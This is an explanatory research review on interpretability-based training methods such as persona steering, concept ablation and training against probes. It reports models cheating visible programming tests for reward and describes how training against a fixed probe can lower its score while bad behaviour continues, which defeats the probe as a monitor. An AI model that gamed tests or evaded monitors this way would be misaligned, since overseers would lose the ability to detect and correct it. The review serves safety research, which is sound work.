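A model's behaviour can change even if the direction stays intact. Developers can write a steering vector into a model's weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that later fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of such an edit, even when the behaviour from before the edit largely returned.

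One can also try to keep a direction from drifting. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction drifts most sharply early in fine-tuning. Its method penalizes changes in the training examples' projections onto that direction. A moderate penalty usually limited the drift without hurting task performance, but a stronger one could interfere with learning.

### Deception probes after reinforcement learning

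Reinforcement learning can make a probe fail even when the reward doesn't depend on the probe. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who trained four models with verifiable rewards, which can be computed by an automatic check such as a set of software tests. The training never optimised against the probe, but the probe's average AUROC outside the training domain fell to 0.376, with a standard deviation of 0.261.

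The results vary too much to be confident that the probes ranked examples in reverse, as an average below 0.5 suggests. If the standard deviation is across the four models, the standard error of the average is about 0.13, so 0.376 is only about one standard error below chance. The result is much better evidence that the probes had become unreliable. It doesn't show that the models had stopped representing the truth, since the probes may have followed another feature that fitted their labels. Jayabahu did not reproduce the failure, so that explanation is untested here.

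### Preventative steering with persona vectors

If a developer knows the direction of an unwanted trait, they can use it to stop fine-tuning from teaching that trait. Chen and colleagues proposed this method in 2025 and called it preventative steering. They compute a persona vector, v, as the difference in mean activations between responses that express a trait, such as sycophancy, and responses that do not. During fine-tuning, they add v to the model's activations at strength ε, and they stop adding it after training. Adding the vector supplies the trait during training, so there is less pressure on the weights to produce it. Suppose that predicting "evil" training answers well requires a value of 5 along v, and the model's own value is 1. Ordinary training would push the model's value up towards 5. If the vector supplies 6, the total is 7, and training instead pushes the model's own value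 down towards −1.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training signal increased activation along the "evil" direction without the vector and decreased it with the vector. After training on strongly evil answers, the model's average evil score was 91.7 out of 100 without steering and 33.3 with it. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection.

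The reversed signal is only part of the explanation. When Grant and colleagues removed the component of the gradient along the evil direction, without adding the vector, the model still became evil, scoring 89.6 compared with 90.0. Forcing the component to reduce the trait lowered the score to 0.5.

Stronger steering lowered the evil score further, but it also blocked some harmless learning. In a version of the data written entirely in capitals, ordinary training made 99.4% of the model's text uppercase, compared with 50.8% under steering at ε = 2. The method also works badly for some traits, such as hallucination, where the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

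Standard capability tests can miss other side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested three models and found that coherence and scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, barely changed, but refusals changed much more. The table shows the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that succeeded after fine-tuning on hallucination data.

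| Model | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination score stayed at 70% or above, so the vector affected refusals more than the trait it was named after. The change in refusals was welcome, but part of it may only undo damage from the hallucination data. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, HarmBench success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests fell in another test. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the small differences are uncertain.

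### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, ablates a concept's direction in every forward pass during fine-tuning, so the later layers cannot learn to use that direction for the new task. The developer stops the ablation after training.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any fine-tuning, that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Fine-tuning the model on bad advice then made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered this to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

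As a side effect, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This loss would outweigh the benefit if the narrow task were worth learning. But the task score and the general alignment score use the same ratings, so any general improvement in alignment also lowers the task score. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model lost a useful ability or only its bad character.

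The effect also depends on when the directions are removed. Removing them from the finished model while it generated text eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) describes a similar contrast with sparse autoencoder features. Setting the features to zero during fine-tuning cut an unwanted behaviour to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability, but setting them to zero only during generation left the rate at 88%.

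When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the weight gradients but left the activations alone, misalignment stayed at 26.6%. This result and the gradient experiment by Grant and colleagues suggest that blocking updates along a direction is not enough. If the direction remains in the activations, later layers can probably still learn to use it.

CAFT also requires someone to find the right directions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT gives a better trade-off than stopping training early, but needs separate interpretability work for each model. Early stopping is simpler and preserved an average of 93% of the task learning in runs where misalignment appeared.

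A softer alternative is to penalise growth in the unwanted features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected 20 sparse autoencoder features that could both cause and reduce misalignment through steering. For a feature that misalignment strengthens, their loss adds

λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's current activation and z₀ is its activation in the original model. Averaged over six kinds of training data, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4%. At similar task performance, it prevented more misalignment than preventative steering did. But misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more epochs, even with a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu think their list did not cover all the relevant directions, and extending it kept misalignment lower.

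### Why a lower score may not mean better behaviour

A developer can also add a probe's score to the training objective as a penalty. This rewards a low score, but the developer wants the behaviour to change. Suppose the model's behaviour depends on a number x, and the probe measures x + y because x and y always rose together in the labelled texts. Lowering either number reduces the penalty. If lowering x reduces task reward and lowering y does not, training will favour lowering y. The score then falls while the behaviour stays the same, and the probe no longer works as a monitor.

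Experiments have confirmed that models trained against a fixed probe can reach low scores on the probe while still behaving badly. This is the concern behind the objection to Steerling's concept loss.

### When training against a probe has worked

One remedy is to keep updating the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) penalises each token's probe score z through

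max(0, 1 + z)

so the loss is zero only when the probe places the token on the desired side with some margin. A second term penalises changes to the model's output on harmless prompts. After every update to the model, the researchers also train the probe further, using the same labelled texts but the model's new activations.

After training with a single linear probe, Qwen3-14B's share of honest answers under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63, and with several probes it rose to 0.75. General abilities barely changed, and the answers stayed coherent. Training also made harmful answers less common in two other models, but these models almost never refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish", and many other answers were empty or garbled. The probe penalises harmful content but does not define what a good answer looks like.

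In reinforcement learning, the penalty must also outweigh what the model gains by misbehaving. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with the reward

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and ψ is the probe's score for cheating, between 0 and 1. With a perfect probe, the rewards would be:

| Attempt | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
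| Honest pass | 1 | 1 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0 |
| Pass by cheating | 0.5 | −1 |

At λ = 0.5, cheating still earned more than failing honestly, and 81% of passing programs cheated, about the same as without a penalty. At λ = 2 or 10, only 1% to 5% of passing programs cheated, compared with 82% to 91% without a penalty. Honest passes also rose, from 5% to 8% of attempts without a penalty to 27% to 32% with one.

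The probe continued to detect cheating in these runs even though it was not updated. This may be partly because Jiang and colleagues had trained it to recognise attempted cheating, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Another reason may be that reinforcement learning uses the score only to rank whole attempts, while the honesty experiment sent gradients through the probe into the activations. The evidence covers at most 360 training steps, and the prompts explicitly permitted shortcuts, which were rare otherwise.

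A third approach is to apply the probe to a model that does not change. *Features as Rewards* (2026) rewards a model for correcting its hallucinations, using probes on the original model's features. It multiplies the probe's score by separate ratings for legibility and relevance, so an unreadable or irrelevant answer cannot earn a high reward from the probe's score alone.

Linear probes can still detect a concept after a model has been trained against a probe for it. In the experiments with updated probes, new linear probes fitted after training had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to those for the original models. Because these probes were newly fitted, the results don't show that a direction the developer validated before training still works.
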